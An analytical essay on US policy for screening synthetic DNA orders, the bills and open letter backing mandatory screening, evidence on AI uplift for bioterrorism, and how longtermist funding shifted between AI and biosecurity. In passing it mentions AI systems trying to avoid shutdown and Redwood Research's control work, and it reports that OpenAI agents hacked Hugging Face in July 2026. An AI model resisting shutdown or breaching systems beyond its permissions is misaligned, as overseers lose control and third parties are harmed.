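The White House issued the replacement, known as NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another institution, will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, as well as benchtop synthesisers, from approved suppliers. The health department will publish the list of suppliers in coordination with the Department of Agriculture, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from the research training organisation CITI Program.

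To get on the list, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA and RNA) with software that NIST has verified. It must also confirm customers' identities, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

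Compliance with the DNA screening policy falls under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. A university that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so university purchasing offices have a strong reason to block orders from unapproved suppliers.

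The policy takes effect in stages and reaches full force in October 2027, about two and a half years after the 2024 framework was due to start.

| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 | S. 3741 (Senate bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Researchers with federal life sciences funding | Researchers with federal life sciences funding | Everyone who sells synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesis machines to buyers in the US |
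| Who checks the suppliers | The suppliers themselves | NIST, which verifies screening software and tests suppliers | The Commerce Department, through audits and tests at random intervals |
| How long suppliers keep records | At least 3 years | At least 8 years | Not specified |
| Penalty | Screening is a condition of funding | Loss of funding; up to 5 years' ineligibility | Damages of up to $500,000 for a person or $750,000 for a company |
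| Position in December 2026 | Replaced | Taking effect in stages | Not passed |

Biosecurity specialists mostly welcomed the policy but noted its limits. Wang (王, 2026) reports several of their reactions in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who helped run the 2024 test of suppliers, worried that a buyer could still split an order among several companies. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy covers only new benchtop machines and merely encourages manufacturers to buy back old ones.

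The largest gap is that NSTM-6 binds only people who take federal research money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25 percent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier with both kinds of customer may screen everyone because that is simpler, but it doesn't have to, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

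Even if suppliers screened 90 percent of orders, the risk would not necessarily fall by 90 percent, because someone with bad intentions could look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity group, has tried to allow for this in its goals for 2030. It wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and outsiders to be unable to tell easily which of the others might let an order through (Monrad and colleagues, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, 2026).

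Epstein and colleagues describe a group of experts who consider screening requirements largely performative, because universities already supervise the laboratories that use synthetic DNA. This is a reasonable argument against doing more about scientists who work at universities, but it is much weaker for private buyers whom no institution supervises, and NSTM-6 does not cover those buyers.

### The bills to cover everyone else

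A president can attach conditions to federal grants, but a requirement for every supplier probably needs a law. On 29 January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill to create one, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741). It would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, including foreign companies. The department would keep a list of dangerous sequences and set up a way to spot orders divided among suppliers without exposing customers' private information. It would have to update the rules at least every two years.

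The House bill, H.R. 10197, also has sponsors from both parties. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) records that they introduced it on 31 August and that it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which had split along party lines over PAHPA in 2023. Neither bill has become law, and both will expire when this Congress ends in January. NTI wants the sponsors to combine them and pass the result early in the next Congress.

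A third bill, H.R. 3029, has got further by requiring less. It would have NIST support voluntary standards, and the House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* praises it for strengthening biosecurity "without regulation". The Congressional Record's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026) reports that the House took it up on 20 July 2026 through a fast procedure that needs a two-thirds vote. It reached the Senate the next day. Members of both parties evidently like the subject, but that is only weak evidence that they would vote for a mandate.

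The AI industry's main contribution to this effort was the Foundation for American Innovation's open letter of 4 June 2026, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. The signatories asked Congress to make screening mandatory during the current session, and to require suppliers to keep records so that investigators could trace an order that screening had missed. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed, as they had the 2023 extinction statement. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI also signed, as did Alexandr Wang of Meta, whose leadership had not signed the 2023 statement.

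The letter was much more practical than the extinction statement because it asked for one particular law. AI companies also had little to lose by supporting it, since the law would regulate a different industry. But executives from several DNA manufacturers signed too, including the chief executive of Twist Bioscience, one of the largest. They have a commercial reason to want a mandate, because it would make less careful competitors pay for screening as well. Mehta and Hopkins warn that it could also favour large suppliers over small ones that cannot easily afford to comply. Critics had raised a similar objection to licences for AI developers.

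The list of signatories is good evidence that support for screening does not depend on one view of AI. It includes Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI Snake Oil* and a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI. The Berkman Klein Center's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) quotes another signatory, Ben Brooks, who called screening "an important and tractable issue."

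S. 3741 does not depend on AI either, and its text never uses the words "artificial intelligence". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, nevertheless endorsed it as a response to AI (Rocco, *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*). *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026) traces the bill partly to a recommendation from a national commission on biotechnology. By 2026 AI was one of several arguments for a measure that biosecurity specialists had been developing for twenty years.

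### Why officials accepted the AI argument

The history of screening fits Tantum Collins's account that officials readily took up the issue of AI-assisted misuse because engineered pathogens were already a national security priority. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The 2010 guidance listed the FBI officials suppliers should contact about a suspicious order. When AI advocates warned that chatbots might help someone carry out a biological attack, several agencies already had staff whose work included preventing such attacks.

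The danger also involved a familiar kind of enemy. Officials could picture a terrorist getting better advice from AI much more easily than loss of control, in which software acts against the people who built it. Many found that hard to take seriously in 2023. In *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026), Senator Tom Cotton talks about "bad actors" and American leadership in biotechnology, the language of an ordinary national security bill.

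This made misuse a useful argument for AI governance advocates to bring to officials, but it also affected which policies they got. Officials who worry about terrorists will support testing AI models for weapons knowledge and checking DNA orders. Those measures do much less about an AI system that pursues its own goals, which many longtermists consider the larger part of the extinction risk.

### How the evidence changed

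In 2023 there was little evidence that chatbots could help someone plan a biological attack, and the first careful test did not support the people who had raised the alarm. In January 2024 RAND published an exercise in which teams playing attackers planned a biological attack, some with a chatbot and the internet and others with only the internet. Expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. The exercise was small and used 2023 models, so it was reasonable evidence about those models but poor evidence about later ones.

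By 2025 the companies were less confident that their models were harmless. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, including filters on dangerous biological questions, because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone with basic training. OpenAI took a similar step with its ChatGPT agent in July. Both companies described the safeguards as precautions and did not claim to have proved that the danger was real. They kept such safeguards on stronger models in 2026. These decisions are some evidence of real concern inside the companies, because the filters annoy paying biologists, though a company might also gain a little from advertising how capable its models are.

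Results outside the companies have been mixed. The signatories of the June 2026 letter say that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in their own fields, but they call the evidence about present threats "genuinely mixed". The research group Active Site tested laboratory work itself in a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, in which 153 novices attempted a series of basic tasks. About 5 percent of those with access to chatbots completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, and the models were again older than today's.

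RAND researchers have also become more cautious. Epstein and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that language models seem able to lower the expertise barrier substantially, so caution about selling synthetic DNA is prudent.

AI may also weaken screening. In October 2025 a team with members from Microsoft, several DNA companies and other organisations showed that AI tools for designing proteins could produce sequences that some screening software missed. The team helped to develop a fix, and in a second test the updated software missed only 3 percent of the dangerous sequences. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that screening against fixed lists will fail more often as AI designs improve. It recommends AI-based screening. It also recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which AI advocates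 helped to create, test biological design tools for dangerous abilities.

### Whether the early warnings cost credibility

Anton Leicht argues that early warnings damaged advocates' credibility. His argument rests on studies like RAND's, which undercut claims that the danger was already present. People who had said it was a few years away were closer to the truth, though politicians may not have remembered who had said which.

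The history of screening shows little sign of this damage. OSTP published its framework three months after RAND's null result, Trump's officials kept the idea despite revoking the order it came from, and a prominent sceptic of AI claims signed the 2026 letter. Screening could survive a disappointing study because its supporters also had an argument unrelated to chatbots. The letter likewise says that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI".

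Null results did more to help opponents of rules on the AI models themselves, because there is little reason to make a developer test for biological misuse if chatbots add nothing to the danger. Leicht's charge is therefore more convincing for bills like SB 1047, although many of that bill's opponents had other objections and might have fought it anyway. An advocate in 2023 could have limited this risk by starting with measures that were worthwhile even if the forecasts about AI were wrong.

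### What AI policy did not carry

Screening is a small part of preparing for a pandemic. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard plan for American biosecurity, covers screening and laboratory regulation in part of one chapter. Other chapters cover detecting outbreaks, tracing attacks to their source, responding, and keeping the country running. AI policy has done almost nothing for vaccines, stockpiles, disease surveillance or local health departments, which account for most of the cost of preparedness.

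The main reason is money. Biden could impose screening by executive order because suppliers and universities would bear most of the cost, but a president cannot create a vaccine programme costing tens of billions of dollars without Congress. The AI argument is also a weak case for much of this work. Fear that a chatbot could help a terrorist is a reason to check DNA orders, but it is not obviously a reason for a senator to fund hospital beds or bird flu monitoring.

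The June 2026 letter shows how narrow the agreement was. It contains no request for vaccines, surveillance or public health funding, even though its signatories include Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and a former division director at BARDA, the agency that pays for emergency vaccines and drugs. Some signatories would probably not have signed if it had included such a request.

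Gronvall supports screening but calls it one tool among many, and wants more resources for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in both natural and deliberate outbreaks. Screening has no secure budget either, because NSTM-6 makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". The approved software and the tests of suppliers therefore depend on the same yearly spending bills as the rest of preparedness.

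## What moved longtermist money and careers

In 2019 longtermists' two main causes, AI and biosecurity, received almost equal amounts of money. By 2024 Open Philanthropy was giving AI more than five times as much as biosecurity. The dates of the grants fit poorly with the idea that this was a reaction to the events of 2023, because Open Philanthropy's published AI grants fell that year and grew fastest in 2025 and 2026.

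### Grants from 2019 to 2026

The table combines several sources that count different things, so the changes between some rows are misleading. A dash marks a year without a comparable biosecurity total.

| Year | AI | Biosecurity | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $40 million | $41 million | Donors across effective altruism |
| 2020 | $50 million | – | Trend in Open Philanthropy's AI grants |
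| 2021 | $59 million | – | Trend in Open Philanthropy's AI grants |
| 2022 | $72 million | – | Open Philanthropy's public grant records |
| 2023 | $46 million | – | Open Philanthropy's public grant records |
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | The funder's own totals |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | The funder's own totals |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected for the year | Over $150 million by September | The funder's own totals |

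Effective altruism, a movement many longtermists belong to, looks for how to do the most good with money and careers. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an 80,000 Hours estimate that effective altruist donors spent about $40 million on AI safety and $41 million on biosecurity in 2019. The estimate can't have included all of Open Philanthropy's $55 million grant to CSET that year, so 80,000 Hours presumably spread large grants over several years.

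The table's figures for 2020 and 2021 are estimates based on a trend line. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, published in July 2022, fitted a straight line to the yearly totals from 2015 to 2021 and found growth of about $9 million a year. The fit was loose, and chance alone would produce a trend that strong about one time in nine. The two estimates, in 2020 dollars, come from working back from the line's forecast of $105 million for 2025.

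The same line gives about $71 million for 2022 and $82 million for 2023. The public records list about $72 million of AI grants in 2022, almost exactly on trend, and $46 million in 2023, little more than half the trend figure. Yearly totals vary a lot because Open Philanthropy often pays for several years of work with one grant, such as $11 million over five years to an AI research centre at Berkeley in 2021. The low 2023 figure therefore doesn't show that Open Philanthropy was losing interest, but it is hard to reconcile with a rush of new AI money that year.

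The jump from $46 million in 2023 to $168 million in 2024 is mostly due to a change in how the money is counted. A later table in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates Open Philanthropy's 2024 AI safety funding at $63.6 million, less than half of the funder's own total of $168 million. Berger explains that the public database generally leaves out money that other donors give on Open Philanthropy's advice. The two outside estimates, $46 million for 2023 and $63.6 million for 2024, show a rise of 38 percent.

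The totals from 2024 onwards are easier to compare because they all come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). AI received 5.6 times as much as biosecurity in 2024 and 5.4 times as much in 2025, so biosecurity grew slightly faster in 2025. The 2026 figures cover a full year of AI grants but only about eight months of biosecurity grants, so their ratio of 6.7 overstates the gap. If biosecurity grants continued at the same pace, they would total somewhat more than $200 million for the year, and the ratio would be a little under 5.

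The gap between the causes therefore opened some time between 2019 and 2024 and then stopped widening. Biosecurity seems to have lost little in absolute terms. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) breaks down Open Philanthropy's grants by area and shows that, compared with the previous five years, AI received more money and other longtermist work received about the same. Lifetime totals for the two causes are also much closer than recent yearly ones. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* gives over $450 million for the AI programme, and Longterm Wiki records over $260 million for biosecurity, a ratio of about 1.7, although the totals may date from different months.

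### Careers

There is much less data on careers. The 2019 Effective Altruism Survey found that 40 percent of respondents put the long-term future first among causes, which would be about 2,600 of the roughly 6,500 active effective altruists. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it can't show what people did afterward, and "the long-term future" includes both AI and pandemics. But it does show that the group was small enough for a few hundred people changing jobs to have been a large shift.

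Programmes that train people for AI work grew. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave a first grant of $250,000 to what became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), then a side project of some Stanford students. MATS pairs new researchers with experienced ones. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the first MATS class had five fellows, and the programme now trains around 100 at a time, several times a year. MATS admits 4 to 7 percent of applicants and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, had trained more than 4,500 people by October 2025.

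These numbers show that many people wanted to work on AI, but they don't show that anyone gave up biosecurity to do it. They also don't show a rush into politics, since MATS mainly trains researchers. One critic of the field's priorities counted at least three AI governance researchers for every advocate, and complained that nobody was taking good policy ideas to decision-makers. If longtermists had reorganised their careers around the policy window, there would probably be more lobbyists.

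Years before a policy window opened, career advice had told people to prepare for one. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, advised readers to spend years building skills and credibility in government, technology companies or the chip industry. This would prepare them for an "AI crunch time", a period of one to twenty years when the most important decisions might be made. He guessed that it would begin between 2025 and 2060 if it came this century. In 2025, 80,000 Hours went further and announced that it would concentrate on helping people work on advanced AI, but the first American window had already closed.

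Some of Open Philanthropy's staff also moved into AI work. Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, took three months' leave in early 2023 to work on AI safety standards that might stop companies from releasing dangerous systems. He later stepped down to work on AI full-time. His leave came after ChatGPT's release but before the extinction statement and the Senate hearing.

Pay may also explain some career moves. Coefficient Giving says that some of the people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies, and that they consider that work comparably useful. Someone may therefore move into AI for reasons that have little to do with what Congress is willing to pass.

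### Telling tractability from attention

More AI spending after 2023 fits either explanation, because attention to AI and the chance of making progress on it both rose. But the two explanations predict different things about when longtermists committed money, what reasons they gave, what they funded, and how they responded when politicians lost interest.

| Question | If longtermists followed tractability | If they followed attention |
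|---|---|---|
| When did they commit the money? | Partly before the attention, to prepare | Mostly after ChatGPT |
| What reasons did they give? | Better projects and better returns | The prominence of the issue |
| Did they fund policy or technical work? | Whichever was making more progress | Mostly policy, where the new attention was |
| What did they do when political interest fell in 2024? | Moved to work that didn't need politicians | Cut back on AI |

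None of these tests is decisive. A funder could respond to both, and some of the predictions are only rough.

### Commitments before ChatGPT

The timing test favours tractability, at least for the early grants. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists 37 grants that Open Philanthropy made from 2015 to 2020 at least partly for their effect on AI governance. Open Philanthropy roughly estimates that 22 were more than 90 percent about governance. The recipients included CSET, CNAS and the Oxford group that became the Centre for the Governance of AI. Of the $72 million in AI grants dated 2022, all but about $1.3 million came before December, when ChatGPT had only just been released to the public.

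Open Philanthropy took its model for this work from nuclear policy. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a study of what might happen to its nuclear weapons. Carnegie's president arranged for the researchers to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and some of the people at the meeting stayed behind to draft a bill. The resulting programme had helped dismantle more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. Much as in Kingdon's account, experts were ready when a crisis made politicians willing to act.

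Early commitments can't explain the later growth, though. Technical AI safety alone received $157 million in 2025, about 50% more than the trend had predicted for all of Open Philanthropy's AI grants. Metaculus forecasters had expected even less, about $70 million. Something after mid-2022 must have changed the funder's plans, and the early grants don't show whether it was better evidence or more excitement.

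### The reasons the funder gave

In 2021 Muehlhauser doubted that anyone knew which AI policies to ask for. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field and found very little agreement, even on whether faster AI progress would raise or lower the risk. He thought specialists had found it harder to agree on a strategy for AI than for biosecurity. By that measure biosecurity looked like the better cause for a policy donor, though his comparison did not cover the chance of passing a law.

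His concern was that a successful campaign might make things worse. Open Philanthropy illustrated this with two imaginary grants of $1 million. A grant with a 60 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 40 percent chance of doing 100 units of good is worth:

(0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40 units

If a grant has the same chance of doing good but also a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, it is worth half as much:

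(0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 100) = 20 units

This harm would come from the policy itself, unlike the backlash in the earlier model of policy work. For example, strict rules in America and Europe could push AI development to countries with lower safety standards. A policy window worsens the problem in one respect, because it raises the chance of passing a mistaken policy as well as a good one.

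*12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 17 April 2023) suggested licences for developing the most advanced models and for assembling large clusters of chips. It also suggested safety testing with independent audits, reports of AI incidents, clearer liability for harm, and a way to shut down large training runs quickly. Incident reporting later became law in California and the EU, but Congress has not adopted licensing.

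He wrote that "much has changed" since his earlier doubts but said little about what. He said he was publishing because many people had been asking him for such ideas after recent advances and discussion of AI. AI's prominence therefore prompted the list, though publishing because people ask is reasonable if they are in a position to use it. He also noted that politics "sometimes shifts rapidly and unexpectedly".

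As far as Muehlhauser knew, none of the ideas on his list was detailed enough for a government to adopt immediately, although experts had begun drafting most of them. He left out new international institutions because he had not seen a proposal that he expected to be both feasible and effective. He made that judgement about tractability a few months before governments met at Bletchley.

According to its review of 2023, Open Philanthropy began to reconsider at the end of 2022 how much its main donors should give to global catastrophic risks, the category that includes both AI and biosecurity. Its staff decided to aim to roughly double this spending over several years if they could find good enough projects. They estimated that the number of projects worth funding had been growing by about 50 percent a year. In 2023, the expansion "was more about staffing than funding", which fits the low grant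 total for that year.

Berger named the surge of interest in AI among the changes that led to this review, so attention was at least part of the cause, but he didn't separate its effect from those of the other changes. Another cause was the collapse of FTX, whose fund had given about $32 million to AI projects between February and August 2022. The collapse left many promising projects without a funder. A third cause was that Coefficient Giving's leaders came to think AI with effects as large as the Industrial Revolution's might arrive within a few years.

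Nobody at Open Philanthropy appears to have cited the stalled pandemic bills as a reason for giving more to AI or less to biosecurity. Neither Muehlhauser's posts nor Berger's explanations of the funder's priorities mention PAHPA in this context. This is weak evidence about private discussions, but nothing directly supports the idea that longtermists turned to AI because they saw pandemic legislation fail.

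Stated reasons are never very strong evidence, because people who follow a fashion seldom say they are doing so. Berger's are a little better than most because they include admissions against his interest. In March 2026 he wrote that he had at first doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed. He had spent most of his career on global health and other causes, and he changed his mind years after the first AI grants.

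### Policy and technical research

If longtermists had followed political attention, most of the new money would probably have gone to policy. The totals alone don't show whether it did. Coefficient Giving says its AI figures cover "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people), and doesn't mention policy. But Open Philanthropy listed policy grants under the same AI heading as technical ones. These policy grants included $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center and about $580,000 for a group that lobbies for AI safety measures in Australia. The totals therefore may or may not include policy. If they don't, the ratios understate AI's lead over biosecurity.

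About $11 million of the $72 million in individual grants from 2022 was clearly for policy or governance, including $4.8 million to CNAS. Another $13 million went to research at MIT on trends in AI and their effects, which Open Philanthropy had previously counted as governance. Governance received between 15 and 34 percent of the money, depending on whether the MIT grant is included. The rest went mostly to technical research and training.

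Coefficient Giving separately reports its grants for technical AI safety, which is research on making AI systems behave as people intend. These grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | $46 million | $157 million | $111 million |
| Everything else in the AI total | $122 million | $194 million | $72 million |
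| Technical share of the total | 27% | 45% | |

Technical research accounted for about 60 percent of the increase, even before counting technical work in the other row. The largest grants of 2026 also went mostly to technical research. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control even if they try to resist. Epoch AI, which is to get $68 million over three years, tracks AI progress and is the only one of the three whose work is much use to legislators.

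The policy share may be small because Open Philanthropy wanted to support more policy work but found it difficult. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that a policy group's sources of money affect its influence, so conservative groups do better with conservative donors and European groups with European ones. Some conservative groups were also a poor fit for Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give most of their money. After the dispute over its influence in Washington, Open Philanthropy had good reason to avoid being the only backer of an AI policy group. It may therefore have preferred technical work less strongly than the totals alone suggest.

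### After politicians lost interest

Political interest in AI fell in Washington during 2024, and Berger called that year's policy progress disappointing. The fall is the best natural test of whether Open Philanthropy's spending followed politicians' interest. If it had, Open Philanthropy should then have cut its AI grants, but it more than doubled them in 2025.

Coefficient Giving also had a specific reason to spend more on research. Researchers could now test on real models some dangers they had previously only argued about, such as an AI system trying to avoid being shut down. In early 2025, Coefficient Giving concluded that research was now held back mainly by a lack of money and people, which a funder can do something about, rather than by a shortage of promising ideas. It then published a detailed call for proposals and made more than 200 technical grants during the year.

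Berger thought Open Philanthropy should have done this earlier. It had struggled to hire senior staff, and after disappointing results from older technical grants, it was slow to notice that newer ones might do better. An organisation guided only by excitement about AI would probably have made the opposite mistake by expanding this work in 2023.

Policy funding continued. Open Philanthropy's governance team launched its first open call for proposals in 2024, covering six subjects from law to international cooperation. Open Philanthropy also gave RAND another $6 million. But it ended its support for the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement. It had given the center $4 million in April 2023, and later gave it an "exit grant" of about $1.9 million, enough for roughly another year. Open Philanthropy gave no reason in the grant notice, so the decision is weak evidence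 of its priorities, but a funder that valued publicity above all would have wanted to keep supporting the organisation behind the most famous statement of 2023.

Biosecurity offers a similar test, because PAHPA, the main preparedness law, had lapsed in September 2023. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness"* lists about $21 million in grants between September 2024 and March 2025. More than half went to groups that work partly or mainly on policy, including $6.5 million to the Council on Strategic Risks and $4.6 million to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. A year after the law expired, the funder still thought biosecurity policy was worth funding.

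Much of the rest went to projects that need no new law. SecureBio received $3.4 million to detect new pathogens, and the University of Pretoria received about $755,000 to study a type of ultraviolet light that may make indoor air safer. The plan of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team now centres on protective equipment, safer buildings, detection of unknown pathogens and fast medical treatments. Congress could make all of these much cheaper for donors, but work on respirators and air cleaning can continue without its help.

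This test is limited because only politicians lost interest in AI safety in 2024. Investors, journalists and the public were still fascinated by AI, and AI companies' revenues were growing fast. The growth in AI grants shows that longtermists weren't simply following Washington, but they could still have been following those other groups.

### The case that longtermists acted sensibly

On the favourable reading, Open Philanthropy prepared before the policy window opened, used it with people already in place, and moved more money into research when research became more productive. It kept the higher standard for grants it had adopted after FTX collapsed, and it kept funding biosecurity. Even after the growth, AI safety was a small field compared with other global problems. Open Philanthropy estimated that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to climate change in 2023 as to AI safety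 and security in 2024. A neglected problem can absorb a lot of new money before the returns fall much.

AI received more than five times as much as biosecurity, while Ord thought the risk from AI was only about three times as large. That difference doesn't show that AI got too much, because good funders don't divide money in proportion to risk. Coefficient Giving says it has historically tried to make the last dollar in each area do about the same amount of good, shifting money whenever one area offers more. By that rule, the right amount for AI could be ten times the amount for biosecurity, or half of it, depending on the projects available.

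Outsiders can't check whether the last dollar spent in each area does equal good. Coefficient Giving publishes its totals and describes many of its grants, but it has not published a comparison of the good that another $1 million would do in AI governance, technical AI research and biosecurity. The public record would look much the same whether a funder followed the principle carefully or used it to justify what it already wanted to do.

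Advance preparation isn't clear proof of good judgement either. People who have spent ten years building a field have friends in it and reputations that depend on it. They were bound to see opportunities there when AI became prominent, and some of those opportunities were real. This concern is somewhat weaker because Open Philanthropy also recorded its failures in the field, including moving slowly into technical research and not foreseeing the opposition to AI safety rules.

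### The case that they followed attention

Critics' best evidence comes from 2026, when Coefficient Giving's AI funding rose very quickly. In March, it warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because it wanted to spend time starting new organisations. In July, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face. In August, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. By September, it expected to commit over $1 billion for the year, nearly three times the 2025 total.

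Coefficient Giving was also approving grants faster. Just 12 days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety. Only one person besides the main investigator now has to agree to a typical grant. Two years earlier, Open Philanthropy had said in its review of 2023 that it wanted to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of some spending in the FTX era. Faster approval may be right if time is short, but it also gives staff less time to notice if they are excited about a grant for bad reasons.

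The hack probably wasn't the main cause of the faster spending. Two staff members had led a project to speed up grants that spring, before it happened. Some of the largest grants also cover several years, so the 2026 commitments are larger than what organisations will spend that year. Even if the hack did move some money, it was evidence of a real failure of control as well as a news story, and it would be a mistake for a funder to learn nothing from it.

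Berger came to treat fast AI progress as the default after it exceeded his expectations for several years, but he warned in a footnote that this was "exactly the sort of extrapolative expectations dynamic that can drive bubbles". Investors in a bubble also have several years of evidence for their expectations. The comparison is uncomfortable for Coefficient Giving because it expects the AI boom to bring new donors into its fields, and it spent quickly partly to build organisations that could use their money.

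AI capabilities have kept improving since he wrote that in March, which weakens the bubble comparison as a criticism of his forecasts. The comparison could still apply to the grants, because AI could be as dangerous as longtermists fear while the 200th organisation working on it achieves very little. More than 200 technical grants in one year is a lot for any team to choose well, and Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on what it can achieve.

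Funding for other causes also grew, which makes it harder to attribute all of the rise in AI grants to attention. Biosecurity grants more than doubled in 2025 and again by September 2026, though Congress had still not renewed PAHPA and pandemics were far less prominent than AI. Coefficient Giving was also giving significantly more to global health and farm animal welfare in 2026. Part of the rise in AI grants came from the funder having more money to give across causes, rather than from tractability or the news.
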